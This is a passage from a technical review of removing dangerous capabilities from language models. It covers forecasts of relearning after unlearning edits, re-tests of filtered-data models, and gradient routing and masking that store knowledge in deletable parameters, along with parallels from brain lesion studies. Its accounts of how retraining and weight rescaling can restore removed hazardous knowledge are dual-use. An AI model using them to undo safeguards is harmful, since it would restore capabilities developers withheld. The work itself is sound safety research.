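| Delete the second weight | 1 | −0.94 |

The reason to expect such a score to predict relearning comes from how training changes weights. If a weight carries input *x* to output *y*, then

gradient of the weight = (rate of change of the loss with *y*) × *x*

When the input *x* to an edited weight is zero on all the retraining data, the gradient is zero and ordinary gradient descent does not change the weight. An edit to weights whose inputs are active only on forget data should therefore survive retraining on retain data.

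Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this argument holds only for small changes and weakens when the retraining includes forget data, which reactivates the relevant inputs. Even training on retain data could reactivate an input by changing earlier layers.

### How well the gap predicts relearning

Chen and colleagues tested both predictors on 30 edited models, covering five methods, three sizes of forget set and two sizes of model. They excluded models that the edit had broken. Retraining used a mixture of forget and retain data, which is where the gradient argument is weakest. They report these rank correlations with the amount relearned, where −1 would be a perfect forecast:

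| Models | Weight distance | Alignment gap |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 | −0.36 | −0.78 |
| 24, without weight pruning | −0.10 | −0.74 |

The second row checks for circularity, because the weight-pruning method and the gap use the same measure of importance. On this evidence, the gap predicts relearning well even for methods designed without it.

However, the reported correlations for the gap don't match the scores the paper lists for each model. Recalculating from those scores for the 24 models in the second row gives the same −0.10 for distance but only about −0.3 for the gap. Rounding can't explain the difference. The gap still does better than distance, but by much less than the paper reports.

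The gap also distinguishes poorly between dense methods, which change nearly every weight a little. Multiplied by 100, the average gap in the 1-billion-parameter model was 3.2 for weight pruning but below 0.005 for the dense methods RMU, GradDiff and NPO. Ranking these three by gap gave exactly the wrong order at both model sizes, with RMU having the highest gap but relearning the most. Much of the gap's success therefore comes from separating pruning from dense methods, which a developer could do without calculating anything.

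A high gap also doesn't prove that an edit removed anything. The random noise in the 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.39, compared with 0.19 for RMU, so a developer would still need to check the score right after the edit. Weight pruning scored 9.2, but of the three it also did the most damage to general knowledge. This damage doesn't fully explain its durability, because when Chen and colleagues compared versions of weight pruning and RMU that performed about equally well on retained material, the pruned models relearned 1.9 to 4.9 times less.

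Computing the gap took 25 seconds for the 1-billion-parameter model, while the shortest retraining test took about half an hour. The time saved would matter most for tests that last days, but the correlations above come from a single pass through the retraining data.

### Equal information, unequal recovery times

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the amount of information an edited model contains about a capability, even if it is zero, can't alone guarantee that relearning will take at least a certain number of steps. They measure this amount as mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

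Forecasting relearning is difficult because networks with identical outputs can learn at different speeds. Take a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, whose output is *a* × *b* × *x*, where *x* is either 1 or −1. The task to relearn is to output *x* itself. The network outputs zero on every input if *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and also if both weights are 0, so in both cases the output gives no information about the right answer.

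For an error of ½(*ab* − 1)², the gradient is (*ab* − 1)*b* for *a* and (*ab* − 1)*a* for *b*. If *a* starts at 0 and *b* at 1, these gradients are −1 and 0, so one training step of size 1 sets *a* to 1 and solves the task. If both start at 0, both gradients are zero and gradient descent never changes either weight. Networks that lack the same information can therefore recover in one step or never recover.

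The order of the original training can also change recovery time while the information stays the same. Rosati and colleagues show this with a network that has one parameter, θ, which is also its output. It starts at 0 and trains on one harmful example, whose label *Y* is either 1 or −1, and on many safe examples with the label 0. Each step moves θ a fraction η of the way to the current label. The harmful example sets θ to η*Y*, and every later safe example multiplies it by 1 − η. After *k* later safe examples,

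θ = η(1 − η)*ᵏY*

However small θ becomes, its sign still reveals *Y* exactly. Suppose *Y* = 1 and η = ½. Retraining on the harmful example then closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, and θ counts as recovered once it is within 0.2 of *Y*:

| Safe examples after the harmful one | θ before retraining | Information about *Y* | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 5 steps |
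| 1 | 0.25 | 1 bit | 6 steps |
| 3 | 0.0625 | 1 bit | 7 steps |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 1 bit | 8 steps |
| Never trained on the harmful one | 0 | 0 bits | 8 steps |

The first four networks contain the same information but recover at different speeds. The fourth, which contains all the information, takes as long to recover as the fifth, which contains none. The example depends on θ being exact, since rounding it to three decimal places would erase the information in the fourth network.

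Rosati and colleagues found a similar trend in a language model with 160 million parameters. The later the target material came in a fixed stream of training data, the faster the model tended to relearn it. They didn't measure whether the information was equal in that case.

They also tested the effect of equivalent weights on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. After an unlearning edit, the model took an average of 252 steps to recover a task, while a version that had never trained on the task took 75. In one run, however, rescaling the edited weights without changing any output cut the recovery time from 280 steps to 25, so slow recovery may not mean that the task was thoroughly removed.

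### The re-test of Deep Ignorance

The same argument affects one of the best-known results on durable removal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over 10,000 steps. They also report that this resistance was more than ten times that of the best safeguards added after training, and that they saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

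In the University of Oxford's announcement (2025), co-author Stephen Casper said the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper is more cautious: it acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, and suggests that good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power.

Rosati and colleagues retrained the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. They also retrained a version of each with rescaled weights, which gave the same answers before retraining but learned at a different speed. The results are averages over three runs, except for the last column, which gives medians:

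| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. Slowing the unfiltered model made it look about as resistant as the filtered one, although its training data was intact. Rosati and colleagues write that the original results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", but elsewhere they limit their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training.

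The narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the faster-learning filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. That difference is uncertain, given three runs and standard deviations of 2 to 5 points. The filtered model had also been rescaled to learn faster, while the unfiltered model was used as released. By Rosati and colleagues' reasoning, a guarantee has to hold for the fastest-learning equivalent weights someone can reach, so a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each model.

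The two studies also measured different things, since one trained models for only 293 steps on test questions and the other for 10,000 steps on scientific text. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly broke safeguards that scramble activations but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. Unrelated text can't supply the missing facts, however fast a model learns. The re-test therefore gives little reason to doubt that filtering kept knowledge out, though it does cast doubt on how much of the measured delay came from the missing knowledge.

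### What a forecast must specify

Like a retraining test, a forecast has to specify the retraining conditions, starting with the data. For the largest forget set, Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter RMU model scored 0.058 after training on retain data, 0.075 after training on forget data, and 0.810 after training on both together. Checking a forecast against only the first two results would have made the edit look durable.

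The **optimiser**, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, no model recovered anything under some optimisers and step sizes, and others ruined every model, so those runs gave no information about the edits. Rosati and colleagues show that, in a simple case, rescaling the weights is exactly equivalent to changing the step size. Researchers should therefore tune the step size separately for each model before comparing recovery times.

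A forecast also holds only for a stated amount of retraining. When Chen and colleagues retrained the models for longer, weight pruning kept its advantage over RMU and NPO, but after ten passes through the data even the pruned model produced most of the forgotten material.

The threshold means little unless the forecast also specifies the test. In the re-test of the released models, filtering delayed reaching 60% accuracy on the training questions by only 25 steps, but lowered final accuracy on held-out questions by almost 15 points.

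A complete forecast might state that a model will keep scoring below 40% on held-out biology questions while it is trained on 100 million tokens of specified text, with any of several listed optimisers. Weight distance and the alignment gap can't provide such a forecast because they only rank edits and don't estimate how many steps or tokens relearning would take.

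## Storing a capability where it can be deleted

Relearning is hard to predict partly because ordinary training does not control where in the network a capability is stored. A developer who wants to delete the capability must first find it, and there may be no single right place to look. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found that the set of parameters an edit must change is not strictly determined. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026) set three requirements for an edit: a developer can apply it after a test has flagged a dangerous capability, it withstands further training, and it leaves other skills intact. None of the unlearning and localisation methods it tested met all three.

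A developer can instead choose where to store a capability before the network learns it. Deletion can then remove more of the capability, and the developer knows in advance which parameters to delete.

### Gradient routing

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which backpropagation calculates by working backwards from the error at the output. Gradient routing, a method from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiplies parts of this backward calculation by a mask that depends on the training example. In a simple version, a layer with output *h* passes on

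*m* × *h* + (1 − *m*) × (fixed copy of *h*)

The copy has the same value as *h*, but the backward pass treats it as a constant. The sum equals *h* whatever the mask *m* is, so the prediction doesn't change. The weights that produced *h* learn from the example as usual if *m* is 1, and learn nothing through this path if *m* is 0. Setting *m* separately for each neuron confines learning from an example to chosen neurons.

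Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small network that compresses images of handwritten digits into a code of 32 numbers and reconstructs the images from it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the code and 5 to 9 to the other, and added a penalty that discouraged large values in the code. To check whether the second half also held information about 0 to 4, they trained a separate decoder on that half alone. The decoder could reconstruct 5 to 9, but its output for 0 to 4 was almost constant. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a split, since a code learned from only one set of digits still supports good reconstructions of the other.

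They then applied the method to a language model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. The forget data were the stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands, a fifth of the total. The researchers added new neurons to some layers, trained the model from scratch while routing selected words in the forget stories to those neurons, and then deleted the neurons. A few steps of training on the other stories repaired the side effects. When only some of the forget stories were labelled, the method removed the capability better than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data.

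### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues, whose Spanish and biology deletions came up earlier, used a stricter variant called selective gradient masking. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget data and sorts the training data into three classes:

| Training data | Reserved parameters during prediction | Reserved parameters learn | Other parameters learn |
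|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | On | Yes | No |
| Labelled retain | Set to zero | No | Yes |
| Unlabelled | On | Yes | Yes |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently.

Switching the reserved parameters off on retain data prepares the network for their deletion. The other parameters must learn to handle this data without the reserved ones, so they don't come to depend on them. The same zeros also occur throughout training, so deletion should disrupt downstream computation much less than zero ablation usually does.

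The method also prevents unwanted weight updates that the original allowed. Cloud and colleagues masked activation gradients, which stops the error signal from passing further back but still lets forget data change the weights that write a layer's result into the residual stream. Shilov and colleagues calculate all the gradients normally, then discard those for the parameters that should not change.

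### The bilingual stories

In the Spanish experiment, the model had 64 million parameters and trained on 1.2 billion tokens of children's stories in English and Spanish. The researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They knew the language of every story, so they could treat a chosen share of the Spanish ones as unlabelled.

With perfect labels, filtering is hard to outperform because the model never trains on any Spanish. But filtering deteriorated quickly when even a little Spanish was left in the training data, while selective gradient masking deteriorated slowly. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking removed nearly as much of the model's Spanish ability as a perfect filter would have. The masked model's English was slightly worse, about as good as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

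To measure how much unlabelled Spanish reached the parameters that would survive, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish. They could then look up how much Spanish an ordinary model needs to do as well as the edited one:

leakage = equivalent Spanish tokens in ordinary training / unlabelled Spanish tokens seen

With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000, a leakage of 0.7%. A filter has 100% leakage by definition, since the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

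In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% for unlabelled shares of up to 40%. Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, even though the same number of reserved neurons made up a smaller share of each larger network.

This trend is encouraging, but it covers only an eightfold range of very small models. Leakage is also a rate, so the total amount leaked can grow as larger models train on more text. If a large training set contained a billion unlabelled tokens on a dangerous subject, a leakage of 0.7% would still affect the surviving parameters as much as ordinary training on 7 million of those tokens.

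### Absorption

Cloud and colleagues call the underlying effect absorption, in which routing a narrow set of examples to one place also draws related, unrouted material there. In a model with 303 million parameters, they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream. The tokens most closely aligned with that dimension after training included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

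A likely explanation is that labelled examples first make the reserved parameters useful for the subject. Those parameters then contribute to predictions on unlabelled examples of the same subject, so they receive much of the correction. Shilov and colleagues tested this by switching off all masking in a trained model and measuring the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than English text.

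The other parameters fit the explanation less well. Their gradients from English were only slightly larger than their gradients from Spanish, yet very little Spanish leaked into them. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a complementary mechanism. The model has shared neurons, which are active on every document, and "sink" neurons, a small random subset of which is active for each source. A fact that appears in only one source sends the same learning signal to both groups. But other documents keep overwriting what the shared neurons have learned, while few of them activate that source's sinks. The sinks therefore learn the fact first, which removes the error that would otherwise train the shared neurons to learn it.

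Absorption makes it possible to predict where a capability will be stored, and so what deletion will remove, even when some of the relevant examples are unlabelled. The prediction is more reliable when those examples closely resemble the labelled ones. The story experiments are a favourable case because the researchers hid labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, such as a dangerous method described in an innocuous-looking document, and the reserved parameters may absorb these least.

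### Biology in Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment used more realistic labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and took each article's main topic from Wikipedia's automatic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the tokens, but articles on other topics also contain some biology. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

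The retraining test mentioned earlier used equal parts biology and other text. The full results include the weak filter:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The advantage over weak filtering is small and may be partly due to the model being slightly weaker. When Shilov and colleagues started from a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, the two recovery curves converged in the later stages. The difference from RMU is far too large to explain this way.

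The method slowed the learning of general knowledge as much as losing 5% or 6% of the training compute would (the paper gives both figures). The slowdown was much larger in subjects close to biology, at 38%. In those subjects, it was 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one.

The model was also poor at biology before the deletion. It performed as well as ordinary training does with 15% of the compute, and deletion reduced this to 1%. Much of the "removal" therefore happened because one head and 64 neurons per layer could not learn biology well. A looser version, with 256 reserved neurons and some weights shared between the two kinds of data, reached the equivalent of 70% before deletion and 12% after. This version better demonstrates storing a capability and then deleting it, but it left more of the capability behind than the weak filter, which left 5%.

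### Whether the network finds another route

Fraser and Wielopolski reserve a direction for a capability instead of a set of neurons. They placed red in a chosen dimension of their colour networks using labels for only about 83 of 96,064 training samples. When they also kept other colours out of that dimension, deleting it raised the error on red from zero to 0.343.

One can compare this with the error of a network that has no idea what colour it saw. Pure red has the values (1, 0, 0). If the network outputs a random colour (*r*, *g*, *b*), the average error is

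⅓ × average of [(1 − *r*)² + *g*² + *b*²] = ⅓ × (⅓ + ⅓ + ⅓) = ⅓

The measured error is about this large, so the rest of the network had no other way to reproduce red. However, all information in these networks passes through a code of four or five numbers. A transformer's residual stream carries information past every layer, and Fraser and Wielopolski leave open whether a language model could use it to bypass an anchored dimension. They didn't retrain the networks after the deletion, so the result concerns only immediate compensation. Across 60 training runs, the deletion also varied much more in selectivity than subtracting the direction during use.

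*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a related method, which keeps a direction ablated throughout fine-tuning and restores it afterwards. One test used models that start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Ablating the directions linked to this behaviour during fine-tuning cut such answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task. If the models had learned the behaviour by another route, the harmful answers should have remained common.

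Miao and Dobs got the opposite result. When they retrained a vision network with its face units permanently off, face recognition returned in full. The difference is probably due to what each network needed to learn to do well in training. The vision network could not do well on labelled faces without recognising them, so training rebuilt the ability elsewhere. A language model can learn to write insecure code without becoming harmful in general, so training put little pressure on it to develop the unwanted behaviour by a second route. Ablation during training is therefore more promising for an unwanted side effect than for a capability the network needs to do well on its training data.

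### Larger trials in 2026

The models that Shilov and colleagues trained are thousands of times smaller than leading ones. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a similar method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Each layer has an extra module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text on a subject always updates its module and only sometimes updates the shared parameters. They scored the models by a

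compute ratio = training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / all its training steps

To compare model sizes, they kept the virology module and deleted the other three. The ratios were close to those of a filtered model at every size, and the ratio on the deleted subjects fell as models grew. With half the labels missing, an 800-million-parameter model had a ratio of 0.60 on the deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. Absorption seems to work in larger models too, though the labels were again missing at random.

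The ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size, and Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the deleted subjects in absolute terms. Resistance to retraining also appeared to improve with size, but the retraining set stayed at about half a million tokens while the original training data grew. Each of the two largest sizes had only one run. Nobody knows yet how instruction tuning affects the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not tested the method at frontier scale or applied it to any production model.

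In their billion-parameter sink-neuron model, Ghosal and colleagues treated each of about 6 million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. Switching off an article's sink neurons removed most facts found only in that article, about as well as retraining without it. Facts that appeared in several articles survived, as intended. This is a limitation for safety edits, because a dangerous capability may draw on many sources, each harmless alone, and would then be stored in the shared neurons.

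In the largest trial, Jin and colleagues started with three already trained mixture-of-experts models, including ones with 26 billion and 35 billion parameters. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that hazardous text activated most relative to general text, and weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text updated only the copies, and general text updated only the original experts, with the copies switched off. They then deleted the copies.

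The deletion was specific. In one model, it lowered accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of random experts left accuracy at 78.9%. Because 64.3% is far above the 25% expected from guessing, the researchers added the light round of RMU mentioned earlier.

They then trained the 35-billion-parameter model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which they had removed the life sciences. The scores are for hazardous biology:

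| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Deletion and RMU | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Deletion and RMU, with the experts reattached for training and then deleted again | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The paper's main result is the last row, where the reattached experts absorbed much of the capability that would otherwise have returned. Only a developer who kept those experts can train the model this way. The public version lacks them, so training it further would probably give a result like the row above, where accuracy rose by about 31 points without any biology in the data. Relocating knowledge after ordinary training therefore protects a released model better than RMU alone, but these results give no evidence that it works as well as reserving the parameters from the start.

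## Lesion size, location and spare capacity in the brain

A developer can decide where a network will store a capability by reserving parameters for it. Neurologists have no such control over the brain and have to forecast recovery from the size and location of an existing injury.

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley removed varying amounts of cortex, the brain's outer layer, from different places in rats' brains and counted the rats' errors in mazes. *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929) reports that errors in difficult mazes rose with the amount of cortex removed, and that the location of the damage made little difference. Lashley concluded that damage impairs a complex ability in proportion to the amount of tissue lost, which he called **mass action**, and that any part of a region can do the work of the whole region, which he called **equipotentiality**. He did not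 apply either principle to simple sensation or movement, which clearly depend on particular areas of the cortex.

Walter Hunter, another psychologist, objected in 1930 that rats use several senses to find their way through a maze. A small lesion may remove only one source of information, while a large one is likely to remove several, so errors would rise with lesion size even if every region had its own fixed function.

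Later researchers kept weaker versions of both principles. Larger lesions tend to cause worse deficits in tasks that draw on many regions, and networks that spread a task across many units often fail gradually as they lose units. But a small lesion in a critical area can be disabling. The control recommended earlier for safety edits, a random deletion of equal size, in effect tests mass action. Mass action did not hold in the language models that Orgad and colleagues pruned, where random deletions did not reproduce the effect of the selected ones.

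### Damage that leaves an alternative

Lesion size is a poor predictor of the outcome when several structures can do the same job, a property called degeneracy, because the outcome then depends on whether the damage removes all of them. For example, a reader can pronounce "table" by recognising the whole word or by applying rules about how letters sound. Someone who loses whole-word recognition can still read "table" aloud but will probably mispronounce "yacht", which breaks the rules. Applying the rules makes up for only part of the lost ability, so a test that used only words that follow them would miss the deficit.

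Switching to an alternative route can be quick, but improving a weak one takes practice. Computer simulations show this difference in a speaker with a preferred route and a weaker route for repeating words. After losing the preferred route completely, the simulated speaker failed at first, then switched to the weaker route and partly recovered. Partial damage to both routes impaired repetition less at first but more in the end, because both routes made errors and the simulation could not determine which to use.

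Researchers can look for the areas that support a recovered ability by disabling more of the brain. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) describes two monkeys that lost the whole hand area of the primary motor cortex, the region most directly involved in controlling movement. Both regained considerable use of the hand after about four months. At nine months, researchers temporarily silenced what remained of the primary motor cortex, but the deficit returned only when they disabled the premotor areas, which already had their own representations of the hand before the injury. Researchers use the same logic to search for backup heads in GPT-2 small.

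### The same damage on one side or both

Many abilities depend on matching regions in the two hemispheres. In the 1950s the surgeon William Scoville removed the hippocampus on both sides of a patient known as HM, who then had profound memory loss. Patients who lose only one hippocampus have much milder problems. But HM also lost more tissue, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of lesion size from that of location.

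In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) separated the effects of lesion size and location. They started from patients with damage to the front of the temporal lobes, which supports knowledge of what words and objects mean. Surgical removal of this area on one side leaves most patients within the normal range on standard tests, although they take two to three times as long to answer. Semantic dementia, a disease that partly destroys the area on both sides, causes severe impairment. The total loss of tissue looks similar in the two groups, but researchers can't match it exactly in patients.

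Researchers trained networks to link the names, descriptions and appearances of 48 objects through two pools of units, one for each hemisphere. Connections were dense within each pool and sparse between the pools. They then removed connections at random, either from both pools or, at twice the rate, from only one. Damage to both pools impaired naming and matching much more than the same total damage to one. With some retraining, even the complete loss of one pool had only a small effect.

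Schapiro and colleagues found no sign that the two sides of their networks store duplicate knowledge, though they can't rule this out in brains. They instead explain the result by the strength of the signals. Damage weakens a pool's activity as well as distorting it, so a badly damaged pool has little influence and the intact pool dominates.

Their simplified mathematics shows how this works. Take the similarity between the activity that an object's name produces and the activity that its picture produces, and suppose that it is 1 before the damage. If *L* and *R* are the shares of connections that survive on the left and right, each side's own similarity falls to *L* or *R*, and its influence on the total falls in the same proportion. The overall similarity is then

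(*L*² + *R*²) / (*L* + *R*)

| Share of all connections removed | Damage split evenly | Damage on one side only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Damage to one side does the most harm when it is incomplete, because a partly damaged pool adds distortion and a missing one doesn't. The last row shows only this lack of distortion, not that a network with one pool works as well as an intact one, since accuracy depends on more than similarity.

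The kind of damage also matters. In the simplest network, which had no feedback connections, removing whole units did equal harm whether they came from one side or both, because removed units leave no distorted signals behind. In networks with feedback, spreading the loss of units over both sides again did more harm than confining it to one, because the surviving units on a damaged side had lost many of their inputs. Deleting whole attention heads resembles removing units, but later heads still receive altered inputs, so neither result transfers directly to language models.

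### Compensation without learning

Most strokes cause no symptoms that anyone notices. Barrett, Denève and Machens (2016) propose in *Optimal compensation for neuron loss* that circuits can make up for lost neurons immediately, without changing any connections.

In their model, other parts of the brain read a signal from a weighted sum of neurons' firing rates. The network keeps the following quantity small:

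(signal − estimate)² + β × cost of firing

The estimate is the weighted sum, and β sets how much the cost of firing counts. Excitation brings the signal into the network and inhibition carries the current estimate, so a neuron's voltage reflects the remaining error. The neuron fires only when a spike would reduce the total of the error and the weighted firing cost.

Suppose two neurons each fire at 150 Hz to represent a signal of 300. If one dies, the estimate drops to 150 and the inhibition drops with it. The other neuron now receives more excitation than inhibition, so it speeds up until the two balance again, at about 300 Hz. This resembles the iterative-inference explanation of self-repair in transformers, in which one component corrects an error that another has left.

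Compensation fails when the surviving neurons can't produce the right sum at any possible firing rates. Barrett and colleagues call this limit the recovery boundary. It depends on which neurons are lost as well as how many.

For an invented example, take ten neurons, of which five add their firing rate to the estimate and five subtract it. Each can fire at anything from 0 to 80 Hz. In the intact network, five neurons firing at 30 Hz represent a signal of 150 or −150. Ignoring the cost of firing, the best possible estimates after various losses are:

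| Neurons lost | Estimate when the signal is 150 | Estimate when the signal is −150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | −150 |
| 2 adding, 3 subtracting | 150 | −150 |
| 5 subtracting | 150 | 0 |
| 4 adding | 80 | −150 |

Losing five neurons does no harm in the second row but eliminates negative signals in the third, because the remaining neurons can't fire at negative rates. The last row has the smallest lesion, but the one surviving adding neuron reaches its maximum of 80 Hz, which isn't enough.

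Barrett and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations with 32 neurons and two signals. The network tolerated an orderly loss of a quarter of its neurons. When the loss reached half and included every neuron that could represent negative values of one signal, the network could no longer represent those values, but its representation of the other signal was largely unaffected. With random losses, it could tolerate losing 70–80% of its neurons if their firing rates had no upper limit, and 40–50% if the rates could not exceed 80 Hz.

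Some animal experiments fit the model. Goldfish use neurons on both sides of the hindbrain to hold their eyes in position. After researchers silenced the left side, the fish could still hold their gaze to the right but not to the left. In the small system that cockroaches use to sense wind direction, killing one neuron doesn't change the firing of the others. The model predicts this too, because no adjustment would help a system with no spare neurons. In the visual cortex of cats, using drugs to silence neurons that respond most to one direction of movement shifted the preferred directions of other neurons towards it. But the drugs acted slowly enough for connections to have changed, and some neurons reduced their firing in a way the model did not reproduce. Barrett and colleagues leave a strict test to future work.

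If they are right, normal performance is a poor guide to how much spare capacity is left. In the example, a network that has lost two adding and three subtracting neurons performs perfectly, but losing one more subtracting neuron would limit it to −80. Barrett and colleagues speculate that Alzheimer's disease produces symptoms when hidden losses cross such a boundary. A language model could likewise be far from its boundary or very close to it after a harmless ablation, and researchers can find out which only by removing more.

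### Remapping in the cortex

Other recoveries take days or months, and researchers have often attributed them to remapping. The classic evidence comes from the touch area of the monkey cortex, where neighbouring fingers activate neighbouring regions. In the 1980s, Michael Merzenich and coworkers amputated a monkey's middle finger and later found that the region that had responded to that finger now responded to the fingers on either side. In other monkeys, they cut the nerve that serves much of the palm side of the hand, and the region that had responded to that nerve came to respond to touch on the back of the hand.

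In *Cortical Representational Plasticity*, Merzenich, Recanzone and colleagues conclude from such work that the inputs driving cortical neurons can become more or less effective throughout life. Later experiments seemed to show much larger changes. In monkeys that had lost all feeling in an arm, the area of cortex that had served the arm responded to touch on the chin.

Randolph Nudo and colleagues made similar maps of the motor cortex by stimulating points on it and noting which part of the body moved. They destroyed part of a monkey's hand area and then trained the monkey to pick up small objects. Dexterity returned in three to four weeks, and some points that had moved the elbow or shoulder now moved the fingers or wrist. Neighbouring tissue seemed to have taken over the lost function.

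These experiments compared maps of whole regions, but Noda, Kienle and colleagues (2025), in *Homeostasis of a representational map in the neocortex*, followed individual neurons in the auditory cortex of mice. They played 34 short sounds and calculated how similarly the population of neurons responded to each pair. The resulting table of similarities is a map of how the cortex relates sounds, and earlier work had found that such maps predict which sounds mice treat as alike.

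They then used a laser to destroy about 34 neurons per mouse, roughly 3% of those they were recording. In one group of mice they destroyed neurons that responded strongly to sound, and in another a similar number that did not respond. Destroying the responsive neurons disrupted the map, even though the analysis covered only the surviving neurons, but the map recovered within three days. In the other group it stayed largely intact.

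Most of the recovery came from neurons that had not responded to sound just before the damage. They began to respond, and their preferences were more likely than before to resemble those of the strongly responsive neurons. Some previously responsive neurons stopped responding. The population therefore recovered its overall pattern without individual neurons returning to their old roles, so the map would have been easier to predict than the behavior of any one neuron.

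In a third group, Noda and colleagues destroyed inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of others. Recovery took more than five days, although some of the destroyed neurons had not responded to sound. The surviving neurons' responses remained less consistent from one repetition of a sound to the next. The number of neurons lost would have predicted about the same outcome as in the first group.

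This result fits poorly with instant compensation, because the first measurements came about a day after the damage, when any instant adjustment had already happened and had evidently not been enough. Barrett and colleagues' model also tolerates the loss of most of its inhibitory neurons. Noda and colleagues attribute the map's stability to continuous adjustment of the circuit rather than built-in redundancy. The two findings can both be true, since the model concerns how accurately other regions can read a signal, which the mouse experiment did not measure.

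### Whether remapping creates anything new

The recruited neurons may have been less idle than they appeared. *A stable sensory map emerges from a dynamic equilibrium of neurons* (Chambers, Aschauer and colleagues, 2023) tracked neurons in undamaged auditory cortex. At any given time, only a minority responded to the sounds played, but the study's model predicts that most would respond at least briefly within 100 days. A neuron that is silent on the day of the damage may therefore already have connections that let it respond to sound.

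Makin and Krakauer argue that recovery in general works by strengthening connections and abilities that were present before the injury. They reviewed the best-known examples of reorganisation and concluded that none meets their definition, which requires an area to receive a new kind of input, perform a computation it could not perform before, and use the result to guide behaviour.

The timing of the monkey results supports them. Most of the new responses to the back of the hand appeared immediately after the nerve was cut, too soon for new connections to have grown. The responses became more precise over the following weeks and months. Signals from the chin seem to reach the arm's territory through an existing pathway in the brainstem. Brain scans also show that people who lost a hand decades ago still have an orderly map of its fingers.

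Makin and Krakauer also argue that the way researchers draw maps can make a patch of cortex seem to have changed function when its responses haven't changed. If a patch responds with a strength of 10 to the index finger and 6 to the middle finger, a map that labels each patch by its strongest response will assign it to the index finger. If researchers then numb the index finger and compare only the others, the label changes to "middle finger", although the response to the middle finger is still 6. Makin and Krakauer cite a brain-imaging experiment in which numbing a finger produced this kind of "takeover". Leaving the same finger out of the analysis of the earlier scans produced a statistically identical map. Anyone who labels each neuron in a language model by the concept it responds to most could also mistake a change of label for a change in the neuron's responses.

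Nudo's monkeys could recover without the changes in the map. Monkeys that received no training also regained their dexterity, in about two months, even though the finger territory near the lesion shrank. Mice provide more direct evidence, because each whisker has its own small patch of cortex and some cells in neighbouring patches also respond to it. After researchers destroyed one patch, no additional cells in the neighbouring patches began responding to its whisker. The cells that already responded to it did so more strongly, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on that one.

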